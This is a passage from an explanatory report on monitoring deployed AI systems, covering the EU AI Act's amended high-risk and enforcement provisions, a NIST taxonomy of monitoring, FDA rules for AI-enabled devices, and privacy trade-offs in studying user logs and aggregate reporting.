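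The middle row is in doubt because of how the amendments are drafted. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* treats the monitoring and reporting duties as applying since August to high-risk systems in certain regulated products. But the amendments also postpone the section of the Act that determines which systems are high-risk. Until that section applies, a provider can argue that it has no high-risk system to monitor. The European Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, which will include an optional template, is not due until September 2027.

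Systems already on the market when the Act's high-risk rules start to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably would not cover an accounting system like Horizon, however much harm its bugs caused.

Enforcement was not delayed in the same way. ComplexDiscovery reports that the Commission's AI Office was still due to take up its full role on 2 August 2026. Under the amended Act, the office supervises AI systems built into the largest platforms and, with some exceptions, those whose provider also made the underlying model. It can order a company to give it access to a system, explain how the system works and keep the relevant data. It can also inspect offices and appoint independent experts. But it may use what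 it collects only to enforce the Act, so researchers will not be able to get this evidence as they can get data under Article 40.

### What American agencies have said

The NIST publication imposes no duties. Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and on workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They sorted monitoring into six kinds:

- whether a system still works as intended
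- whether the service runs consistently
- how people interact with it
- whether it is secure
- whether it complies with the rules
- what large-scale effects it has

The participants agreed that monitoring was needed but had few trusted standards for it, and some said it was often unclear what to measure. One called recording the uncertainty in the results "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored". The routing example shows why this matters, since an operator who saw no fall in a sample of 600 might conclude that nothing was wrong, even though the sample was far too small to show a fault affecting 0.8% of requests.

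Information is also scattered. A developer may not know how people use its model unless the company that built a product on it shares that information, and a company that rents a model cannot see inside it. Workshop participants did not know where to report bad behaviour by a model, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. They also thought that incident records depended heavily on press coverage, much as court records depend on who can afford to sue.

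Medical devices have firmer rules. Manufacturers in the United States must report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, whether or not the device contains AI. But a program whose accuracy slowly declines may never cause an injury that anyone traces to it. In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance encouraging makers of AI-enabled devices to plan how they would monitor performance after release. That September, it asked the public how best to measure the performance of such devices in real use.

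### Observation and users' privacy

The privacy controls that slowed Anthropic's search for its 2025 bugs also protected users. The company has since said it will build tools to investigate users' complaints without weakening that protection.

Removing names does not always make users anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite research on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. The research found that the times and details in an incident report could identify the user even when nothing else did. Contracts and data-protection law may also prevent a company from sharing its logs with anyone who could check them.

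The amended AI Act, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves data-protection law in force but adds an exception. A company may now process closely protected data, such as people's ethnicity or health, to find out whether a system treats groups unequally, but only if less sensitive data will not do. It must not give other parties access to the data, and must delete it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. These conditions protect the people concerned, but they also prevent outside researchers from repeating the company's analysis on the same data.

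Another compromise is to publish only totals. Some AI companies use software to group conversations and report what each group has in common, without showing anyone the conversations. Researchers who built one such tool acknowledge a trade-off between privacy and detail. If a company reports only patterns that occur in at least 1,000 conversations, a fault that harms people in 500 conversations will not appear in its figures.
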